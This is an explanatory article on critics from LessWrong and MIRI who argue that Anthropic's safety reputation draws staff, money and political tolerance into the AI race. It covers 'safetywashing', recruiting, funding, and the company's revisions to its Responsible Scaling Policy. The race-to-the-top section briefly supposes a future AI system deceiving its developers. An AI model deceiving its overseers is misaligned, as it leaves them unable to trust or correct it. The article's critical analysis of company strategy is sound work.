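# Rationalist and MIRI critics who say Anthropic's safety reputation fuels the AI race

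## What Anthropic set out to do, and what "safetywashing" means

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. They thought advanced AI might end in catastrophe, and that people who took this danger seriously should be among those building it. Anthropic now trains frontier models, which are among the most capable that any developer has built, and competes with OpenAI and Google for customers.

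Many of Anthropic's harshest critics share its fears about AI. Some are rationalists from the community around the web forum LessWrong, where the risk of human extinction from AI has been a leading subject for years. Others work at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that calls for an international halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. These critics argue that Anthropic's reputation for safety draws staff, money and public tolerance into the AI race, which its founders hoped to make safer.

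Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that more than 100 protesters stood outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November 2026. They wanted a ban on using AI systems to autonomously build more powerful AI. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned as an Anthropic researcher two months earlier. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

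### Why the founders left OpenAI

The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive and president, led the group that left OpenAI. Their accounts of the break are mild. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei said that the people around him at OpenAI held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues. One was that models keep improving, almost without end, as developers add computing power. The other was that scaling must be accompanied by "alignment or safety", because computing power alone does not teach a model what its values are. Daniela Amodei, in a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, said that the seven founders were "running towards something" rather than away from something.

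Former employees were blunter, telling Nolan that the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An earlier Fortune profile of Dario Amodei mentions a related worry that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety.

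The belief in scaling matters as much to the later dispute as the belief in safety. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked out the "scaling laws" that relate a model's performance to its size and training, and their team had led the training of GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They had experience in capabilities work, which makes AI systems more capable, as well as in making those systems safer.

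Anthropic's first money and staff came largely from people who worried about AI. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reports that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the first funding round and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part. Nolan found that most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that uses evidence to try to do the most good, and its followers came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers.

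The founders also wrote their purpose into the company's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally has the power to choose a majority of the board. Developing advanced AI is itself part of the stated purpose, and these arrangements bear on how Anthropic does it.

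### Why safety research might need frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published two years after the company's founding, sets out the reasoning behind that assumption. It starts from the premise that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well reliably. It then argues that researchers will not solve this problem by theory alone, because the range of possible systems and failures is too large. They also have to run experiments, many of them on large models.

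Anthropic gave several reasons for that last step. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human ability. Some safety techniques work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers against a written set of principles and then learns from the criticism. Researchers need to see how a technique's results change as models grow. Anthropic also expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, convincing proof would have to come from work on large models. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because studying a model's inner workings, or how training changes it, requires control of the model.

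On this reasoning, a safety organisation must build frontier models, or at least stay close to those who do. *The Checklist*, an essay on strategy from inside Anthropic, argues that the company could lose most of its chance to contribute if it ran short of computing power or if one training run failed. It therefore calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the current phase, subject to safety constraints that might be very demanding.

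Anthropic acknowledged this danger. In the same 2023 essay, it described a "difficult trade-off" in which it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It said it generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress across the field, and it announced plans for public commitments that would tie more capable models to safety standards. Anthropic had therefore already raised the critics' central objection itself. The critics disagree with the company about whether it has kept the balance, and some doubt that anyone could.

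Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard AI safety might be, without committing to one. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI. Anthropic's task would then be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm". It added that it should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. A reader who thinks the pessimistic scenario is likely will see far less value in another frontier developer, however careful, than a reader who puts most weight on the intermediate one.

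### The race to the top

The other half of the rationale concerns competitors. Many people fear that AI companies will race to the bottom, each skimping on precautions because it expects the others to. Anthropic hopes to reverse this. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "ignite a race to the top on safety" as a company value, so that developers have to compete to build the safest and most secure systems.

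In a race to the top, one company shows that a developer can take precautions and still sell a leading product. Customers, recruits and regulators then begin to expect the same precautions from every developer, which puts rivals without them at a disadvantage. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a sceptical essay, grants that some of this happens, since customers complain when a model is unreliable, and once one company finds a fix, others face more pressure to do the same. The idea has lasted as Anthropic has grown. A company spokesperson told Nolan in November 2026 that Anthropic had sought to show "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially".

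Daniela Amodei made the commercial version of the argument at Stanford. She said that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which avoid risk and don't want a model that makes things up or produces harmful answers. Until recently, she saw safety and revenue as fully aligned. She now sees a tension over time, because models' abilities are growing faster than the company's understanding of the risks. As an example, she cited a model that Anthropic had held back from general release for fear that it would be used in cyberattacks.

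That argument is strongest for faults that a buyer can notice. A bank that pays for Claude will find out if it invents figures. The bank has no comparable way to find out whether a future system would deceive its developers, and if such a system caused a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on people who had never been customers. For these dangers, the race to the top has to work through regulators, public opinion and researchers' consciences, where a reputation for safety can also have more influence than the facts justify.

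Both halves of the rationale require Anthropic to be near the frontier of AI development. Its researchers need models worth studying, and a company that few people buy from or want to join would put little pressure on its rivals.

### Scholl's "Safetywashing"

Critics now use the word "safetywashing" for an undeserved safety reputation. It came into wide use on LessWrong through a short post of 1 July 2022, *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022). Scholl's example of greenwashing, the environmentalist term he adapted, was a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. He wrote that Chevron spends little on the preserve's upkeep and many millions on television advertisements that present it as evidence of environmental care. In a footnote, he warned that the spending claim came from a book hostile to the company and that he had confirmed only that the preserve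 and the advertisements exist. He proposed "safetywashing" for the same practice in AI, where a project is presented as more helpful to safety than it is.

In his account, greenwashing can be truthful and do some good. His second example was the hotel sign that asks guests to reuse their towels. He guessed that such signs do slightly more good than harm and that some of the people who put them up care about the environment. He also suspected that hotels would care less about wasted water if water were cheaper. Financial incentives can thus influence which good things a business does and how much it publicizes them, even when the good is real.

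The field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, was attracting more money, attention and willing helpers every year. He predicted that as it grew, people would gain more by making their projects look better for alignment than they were.

The post does not mention Anthropic. Scholl's one example from AI is an unnamed company that had recently launched with the aim of training transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) to use every API in the world. An API is the interface through which one program operates another. The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good to safety, but he knew its plans only from its website and said he might be missing something. The post is evidence only of a general worry among LessWrong writers in 2022.

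Scholl did not claim to have coined the word "safetywashing" either. When one commenter recalled hearing it often among people in AI ethics in 2018, Scholl replied that he had searched for it before writing and had not seen much. In a 2024 paper also titled *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues gave the word a technical sense, applying it to safety benchmarks whose scores largely track a model's general capability.

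### From misleading claims to bent judgement

In a comment under the post, MathiasKB wrote that safetywashing also misleads people who earnestly care, by persuading them that they are contributing. He had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and had come to think he had been looking for something that resembled a contribution to safety, with only a strained explanation of how it would help.

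Scholl's reply is closer than the post to the later case against Anthropic. His impression was that people often mistakenly conclude that capabilities work will somehow help with safety "just because an org's leadership pays lip service to safety concerns", even when the organisation devotes only a small share of its resources to safety and actively tries to advance the state of the art. Here the person misled is a prospective employee, and the harm is that a talented researcher who is worried about AI ends up making it more powerful. Scholl named no organisation in this comment.

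Another commenter, jimrandomh, doubted that the plainer kind of safetywashing would fool a clever person who examined the claims. But he expected it to hinder efforts to get politicians or the public to pressure AI companies, and to help some capabilities researchers live with what they were doing.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that maintains LessWrong, wrote in a later review of Scholl's post that he had used the term "safetywashing" at least once every week or two over the past year. He has since given it a meaning that depends less on false advertising. In a LessWrong discussion about safety research inside AI companies, he said he meant people who are trying to do safety research at such a company while its financial and reputational incentives substantially skew the work. He was answering someone who had asked whether he meant researchers whose work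 is useless or harmful and who would do better elsewhere, which he said was not quite right. The researchers' reasoning errors may lean heavily towards whatever benefits the company, or the work as a whole may look more like a product of those incentives than of a straightforward concern about risk. The process can be subconscious and spread over many people. Habryka admitted that outsiders will find it hard to judge, because self-deception runs deep.

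Under this definition, a researcher can be safetywashing even if they are honest. The fact that safety work profits the company doesn't prove safetywashing, since good safety work may do that too. The evidence has to be a pattern of mistakes that favour the employer. The participants disagreed about blame. One compared the case to giving a tobacco company cover by doing safety research for it, and said the scientist would be responsible whatever they intended. Another thought that moral accusation would only make people defensive, and that showing them the effects of their work would change more minds.

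### The critics and their three charges

Besides Habryka, four writers appear often in this dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and has warned for about two decades that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Nate Soares leads MIRI and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Rob Bensinger has long worked on MIRI's public communications. Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that covers AI development in detail.

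These critics do not all hold the same view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifice, and with a relatively strong safety culture that he still thinks is inadequate. His verdict depends on how hard the AI safety problem is. Anthropic looks great if the kind of work it does can solve the problem, but if the problem is much harder than that, things look "rather grim for everyone". MIRI bases its call for a halt on the more pessimistic view.

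The criticisms also differ, and critics and defenders often shift between them. The charge of insincerity is that Anthropic's leaders don't mean what they say about safety, or mean it less than they let on. This charge is about motives, so the best evidence would be private statements, or choices that make sense only if safety was never the aim. Choices that sacrificed something for safety, such as those Mowshowitz credits, count against it.

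To show that Anthropic broke its promises, critics need a dated record of what its leaders told investors, recruits and the public, and of what the company did afterwards. A broken promise would not prove that the leaders lied, because people can make a promise in good faith and later break it under pressure.

The charge of acceleration is that AI development is moving faster than it would have without Anthropic, or without the trust that its safety reputation earns. This could be true even if the company's leaders are sincere and have kept every promise. In an early version of the charge, a commenter on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, the LessWrong thread about the 2023 essay, feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, "the two ostensibly safety-minded orgs", were speeding up both hype and progress by racing each other. Supporting the charge requires evidence about what would have happened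 if the same researchers and investors had gone elsewhere. It also requires separating the effect of the reputation from that of good engineering and ample funding, which would have made Anthropic a strong competitor whatever anyone thought of its motives.

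## How critics say a safety reputation speeds up AI development

Critics argue that Anthropic's reputation as the careful company brings it things that speed up AI development, such as engineers, capital or freedom from outside interference. They add that the belief behind this reputation is itself a reason to race. Much of their evidence comes from arguments on LessWrong and X in which Anthropic employees also took part and sometimes conceded points.

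### Staff

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, wrote on LessWrong that dozens of people who do capabilities work at Anthropic would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He said they accept it at Anthropic because they think the world is better off with the company at the frontier. He thinks OpenAI's nonprofit structure once attracted talented people in the same way. If Samin is right, some of the people who were least willing to join the race have joined it because of Anthropic's reputation. He gave no source for "dozens", and only the employees know what they would have refused elsewhere.

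Bensinger wrote that much of the effective altruism (EA) movement's work on AI risk seems to function in practice as a "talent pipeline for Anthropic". He still thought EA's overall effect on the risk was probably positive, but he was highly uncertain.

Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the large EA funder Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving the same funder, where he had worked full-time since 2019, to help design Claude's character. The EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours recommends jobs at Anthropic, although one LessWrong commenter said it seems to pick roles at least loosely connected to safety.

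Habryka estimated that Anthropic employs about 55% of the safety people in EA, weighted by talent. He had made spreadsheets over the years and had discussed the figure with other people. When he listed organisations with full-time safety staff, Anthropic's share was well above half, but he considered that an overcount. The person he was arguing with doubted the estimate, especially if it included non-technical people. The estimate is also hard to check because the weighting depends on a judgement of how good each person is.

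Habryka's number covers safety staff, whereas Samin wrote about people who make models more capable. If more than half of EA's safety talent works for one AI company, fewer people are left to do safety work independently or to criticise that company. That is a drawback, but it does not by itself make AI progress faster.

In another LessWrong exchange, Beth Barnes, who leads METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, gave a more concrete list. She named from memory 30 Anthropic employees with several years' experience in technical safety work, and expected to be wrong about two or so. By her account, 21 had worked on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the other nine in academia or nonprofits. Anthropic therefore moved most of the people on her list from one frontier developer to another, which is a weaker effect than drawing them into the industry.

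Anthropic's safety reputation is only one possible reason researchers leave OpenAI for Anthropic. White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes a commentator who thinks OpenAI lost huge amounts of talent to Anthropic in particular. The commentator blames conflict within OpenAI over its sudden change from a research lab into a consumer company, but also says Anthropic appeals to researchers because they can build immensely powerful AI there while seeing themselves as people who care about the dangers.

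The best evidence that Anthropic's safety reputation helped it recruit comes from one of its employees, Drake Thomas. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces a 2026 exchange between Thomas and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that Anthropic had used its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable, to recruit people worried about safety. Thomas agreed that the policy had "definitely played some role". He thought that talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered significantly more, and he regretted any part he had played in this. Thomas had little to gain by conceding the point, so it is reasonable to believe that the reputation helped Anthropic hire. He did not say how many people it brought in, or how many of them went on to do capabilities work.

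### Money

Like Tallinn and Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried was an early backer with ties to the safety movement. A cryptocurrency entrepreneur and EA donor who later went to prison for fraud, he bought about $500 million of non-voting shares after the first round. Critics see this as money from the safety movement that helped start another competitor.

Tallinn doubts that his investment made much difference. He told a critic on LessWrong that Anthropic's founders could have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better valuation. As he understood it, they had not wanted the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. He thought it plausible, though unclear, that pointing to "aligned" investors had helped with early recruiting. Tallinn has an interest in this account, since his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety.

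Around the time he invested, Tallinn talked to Soares and Yudkowsky about how the investment might signal approval of Anthropic, which made him hesitate. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong writer, turned down a chance to invest, mainly to avoid sending that signal or getting personally involved in something he thought increased the risk. If Tallinn is right about the venture capitalists, the early investors' reputations may have been worth more to Anthropic than their money.

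Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought it plausible that the RSP had helped Anthropic raise money from safety-conscious investors. Thomas would not discuss fundraising but pointed out that the first round took place well before the policy existed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the company's prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The first round and Bankman-Fried's purchase together make up less than half of one percent of the amount raised. In November 2026, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). This money matters to the speed of AI development because Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power.

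It is less clear that a reputation for safety attracted the later investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company's list of risks to its business includes Dario Amodei's reputation. Anthropic evidently thinks his reputation matters to shareholders, but a chief executive's reputation covers much more than safety. Anthropic also warns there that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions this danger only briefly, and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He concluded that the company wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. If investors had been paying mainly for safety, Anthropic would have had reason to emphasize its commitment to it.

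Anthropic's other source of money is its customers. Daniela Amodei has said that businesses want a safe and reliable model, but market commentators give more weight to programming. The newsletter Forward Future cites data from the spending-management company Ramp in which 34.4% of businesses had adopted Anthropic's products and 32.3% had adopted OpenAI's. It attributes Anthropic's lead largely to Claude Code, a tool that carries out programming tasks. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a page for investors, also ranks coding first among Claude's selling points. It ranks reliability for regulated industries second, and gives some credit for that to Anthropic's legal structure and published safety research.

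Neither source reports customers' own reasons for choosing Claude, and Anthropic's growth alone does not show that its reputation caused it.

### Permission and reassurance

Critics also argue that the reputation makes it socially acceptable to build frontier AI and easier for outsiders to tolerate it. Habryka said that senior Anthropic employees benefited hugely from the RSP because it gave them "social license to work at Anthropic" and reduced pressure from critics. He said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company had committed not to push the frontier. He said they offered this as a reason to worry less while justifying their own participation in the race.

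Ben Pace, an administrator of LessWrong, made a harsher version of the argument in the discussion under *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a post about an essay by Dario Amodei. Pace credited Anthropic with some good alignment work but thought it was doing more damage than OpenAI, because no other company was so effective at giving people who fear extinction an incentive to "sell out", silence themselves and go along with commercial pressures. He added that OpenAI had been the most effective at this while the Amodeis were still there. Pace admitted that his uncertainty about the relative harm spanned orders of magnitude.

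Another commenter in the thread guessed that Anthropic did about three-quarters as much harm per dollar as the average AI company. The commenter still saw a significant chance, though less than 50%, that Anthropic would be the worst AI company, because it paid more attention to safety than the others but not enough, which might create a false sense of security and so prevent good regulation.

At least one employee's account does not fit the description of selling out. The employee, who joined in 2021, keeps a written list of events that would lead them to resign, including a severe or wilful violation of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. They had also committed not to count their pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. A critic then asked what could count as a violation if the company's 2026 rewrite of the policy did not.

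Bensinger criticises what Anthropic tells the public. He judges the company by its average statement, giving more weight to those it tries hardest to publicise. He thinks an uninformed listener would hear a normal company talking about benefits, challenges and responsibility, and wouldn't learn how dangerous the situation is. Dario Amodei has put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly", but Bensinger points out that Amodei said this on stage in reply to a direct question, and in words that mean little to people outside the field. Anthropic's website has no banner that warns the public plainly and asks people to write to their representatives.

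Bensinger objects even more to what Amodei has told lawmakers. In one statement, Amodei called long-term risks "abstract and distant" and suggested approaching them indirectly, through more imminent ones. Bensinger considers this indefensible from someone who expects extremely powerful AI soon. Such statements can speed up AI development because a reassured government has less reason to slow anyone down.

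Some people outside MIRI share part of this complaint. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, thought Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* strongly implied that Anthropic "has this covered". He disagreed, and expected that many of Anthropic's safety staff did too.

Bensinger concedes that Anthropic is more candid than OpenAI, and far more candid than an ordinary company is about its products. He rejects both comparisons as the standard, because he thinks a company endangering everyone in the world can begin to justify itself only if it raises the loudest possible alarm. Pace makes a related claim that Anthropic has rarely if ever explained why it is ethical to speed up AI progress. That goes too far, since the company gave reasons for working at the frontier in its 2023 essay on its core views and acknowledged the danger of acceleration. Pace can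 fairly say that Anthropic has not given a sustained public answer to people who think those reasons are wrong.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns to pause all frontier AI development, argues in *Anthropic delenda est* that Anthropic's reputation also protects its competitors. She thinks many people feel unable to oppose the AI industry unless all of it is bad, so one company that calls itself good makes the rest harder to regulate. This account of public opinion is plausible, but she names no official or voter who held back for that reason. Warnings from a respected developer could also make regulation easier to defend.

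### Belief as a motive to race

The remaining argument applies even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere. People who think AI could kill everyone, and that they would build it more carefully than anyone else, have a strong reason to build it first. That reason grows stronger the more they fear that a careless developer will beat them.

Jacob Coxon compared OpenAI and Anthropic when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had done three years of research on training AI models, most of it at OpenAI. Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not deeply internalised what was at stake, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

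In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried about the future, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing their models. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he can have seen only a limited amount. But he left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, so he gave up a good deal to say this. He still holds shares in OpenAI.

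Two senior colleagues confirmed parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon that staff earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. In the rest of his reply, quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team and was speaking for himself, said that more senior employees are more concerned. He thinks AI companies keep building because they face commercial pressure and fear less responsible competitors.

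These statements count against the charge of insincerity, because people who did not believe in the danger would be unlikely to volunteer that their employer has no plan for it. They also support the idea that fear of competitors helps keep Anthropic racing. It is less clear how much speed that fear adds. By Coxon's own account, OpenAI's staff take the danger less seriously, and OpenAI races too. Marks named commercial pressure alongside fear, and so does Anthropic in a way. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Karnofsky, in an interview with Wiblin, rejected the view that staying at the frontier mainly encourages racing as a serious misunderstanding of the strategic situation.

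### Where the critics differ

Yudkowsky never relied on Anthropic's promises. When the company rewrote the RSP in 2026, he said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the "tiniest credence" in it. As far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to do something safe and expensive later had backed out when the time came. He made one exception for Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board. Yudkowsky advocates an international ban, which would bind both Anthropic and its rivals without depending on anyone's good intentions.

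Soares leads the organisation that campaigns for that ban, but in this dispute he makes a general argument about research time. He holds that making AI safe will need a lot of serial research, in which each step has to wait for the one before, so hiring more researchers can't easily make up for lost years. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a LessWrong post by another writer, applies this argument to the company. The writer credits Anthropic with seriously signalling that the industry may need to slow down for six to twelve months, but wishes it would say that the necessary stop might last more than a decade.

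Bensinger says people can accept his criticism of Anthropic's candour even if they think the company has a chance of aligning superintelligence, because a developer that believes in its own chances still owes the public a clear warning.

Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and focus on campaigning for a pause, but he doesn't base this on the RSP. He says the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it, so dropping it was right, though people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. He thinks that if Anthropic stopped because of the policy, it would look as if it had accidentally sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold everyone else back. Elmore, by contrast, wants a pause that ends frontier development at every company, and warns that campaigners who spare Anthropic would help it win.

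Mowshowitz gives the most mixed verdict. He thinks that Anthropic broke important promises that people had relied on, and that its leaders have rarely described the danger with proper urgency. He also thanks the company for announcing its policy change in advance, credits it for standing up to the US Department of War, and expects it to behave much better than its least responsible major rival. He no longer expects Anthropic to stop if stopping would seriously hurt the company, however risky it becomes to continue. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes an extended pause that does seriously hurt it.

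## The promises, releases and lobbying that critics cite

In November 2025, Samin collected most of the evidence cited against Anthropic in one long LessWrong post. He addressed it mainly to the company's staff and asked what evidence would make them leave. Much of the post compares what Anthropic's leaders said about the frontier, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and regulation with what they later did.

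Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that someone should collect this evidence. But he advised readers to treat the post roughly as a compilation of links and to ignore most of Samin's narrative around them. He found it very hard to tell what Samin knew from what he had inferred. For example, the post claims that Anthropic is now about as focused on commercial products as OpenAI, but Ngo could not tell whether Samin had compared the two companies' staff, computing power or executives' time. Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. His advice is still sound, because the post mixes public documents with anonymous reports, and the charges vary a good deal in strength.

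### The promise not to push the frontier

Anthropic's public statements from 2023 describe restraint. In its March essay on its core views, the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began to release Claude only once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. That month, Dario Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead, build far bigger models than other companies or stir up hype. He said it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". Some people wanted more restraint, and a 2023 plea on LessWrong asked Anthropic's staff not to release Claude at all.

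None of these public statements includes a promise that Anthropic would never release the world's most capable model. The stronger assurances come from people's accounts of private conversations. Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, understood that the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, talked with Amodei in October 2022 and came away believing that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor to raise the public standard before catching up. Samin, without identifying a source, reports that Nishad Singh, a former executive at Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same impression as Moskovitz.

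Memories of such conversations are weak evidence. One LessWrong writer recalled an employee saying that Anthropic meant to stay 18 or 24 months behind the frontier, but the employee later denied saying it. Samin first published a line about staying near the front as a quotation from an employee, when it was actually how Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, remembered what an employee had told him. Samin deleted the line and apologised after a reader pointed this out.

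In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, announcing that the model outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks and that the company was pushing "the boundaries of AI capabilities". Branwen thought the first two generations of Claude had fitted the policy he remembered, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Claude 3, as Anthropic described it, did not fit that policy.

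Arnold raised Moskovitz's understanding with several Anthropic employees at a social event. Some of them replied that staying behind had been the company's working priority for a time but never an explicit commitment. Arnold suggested that Moskovitz and Branwen might have read too much into what they heard, or that Amodei might have explained himself badly, changed his mind, chosen words that reassured without committing him, deceived himself or lied. Arnold argued that even bad communication would be serious in someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology. He thought most of these explanations gave people reason to discount Amodei's later reassurances too.

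Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, judged that Anthropic's leaders were "either dishonest or negligently-bad-at-self-modeling" about whether they would push the frontier, although he thinks that pushing it was probably good. The evidence roughly supports his judgment but does not show which alternative is right. Several people heard similar assurances, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but nobody has produced a written promise that would settle the question. Mowshowitz, who had the same impression as Moskovitz, adds a complaint that does not depend on anyone's exact words. He argues that Anthropic knew people were making major life decisions based on the belief that it would not push the frontier, and he saw no sign that anyone there tried to correct it.

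### The written commitment to pause

By March 2024, Hubinger was saying that Anthropic had changed its strategy from thinking carefully about when to release models to writing down safety commitments and then scaling within them. Critics have much better evidence about these commitments because Anthropic published them.

The first RSP, of September 2023, grouped models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it", because it would have to act on parts of the policy before it could specify the rest. But it committed to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to follow the required safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called this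 commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally.

One critic complained at the time that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and were in large bold type on the second page, and he called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". He also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on that question, and by April 2026 the market's probability had fallen to about 0%.

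Hubinger has since said he was defending only the clarity of the conditions and never claimed that Anthropic could not change them. His colleague Drake Thomas also thinks critics have taken the exchange out of context. Still, the person Hubinger was answering wanted to know when Anthropic would stop, and they could not learn that from a condition the company can rewrite before it applies.

Samin accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening the policy well before 2026. The changelog reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) supports him on one point. The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to defining the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. Samin found that this commitment had disappeared in October 2024, but Anthropic did not list the change until the following version, in March 2025. He also found that a commitment to plan the company's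 finances around a possible pause had been removed, and the changelog has no entry for that change.

Another of his examples is weaker. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. The timing looks bad, but the company listed the change and justified it by saying that misuse by many users was a more likely danger than theft by a few employees.

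### What the 2026 rewrite changed

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company dropped that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

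The new policy includes more reporting than the old one. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify their dangers. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a model that could greatly speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

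Some of Anthropic's promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors and don't apply in a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

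Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, without restoring the unilateral commitment to pause. In April 2026, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, and described the revision as mostly a clarification. Later that month it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose most of the board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, at least 200 employees have access to the completely unredacted Risk Reports, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance did.

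### Karnofsky's defence and the critics' reply

Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, and he argued for the 2026 rewrite. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He and METR wanted to push companies to prepare safeguards sooner and to test practices that governments could later require. METR's first post on the subject suggested that developers include an escape clause in case careful companies slowed down while careless ones rushed forward.

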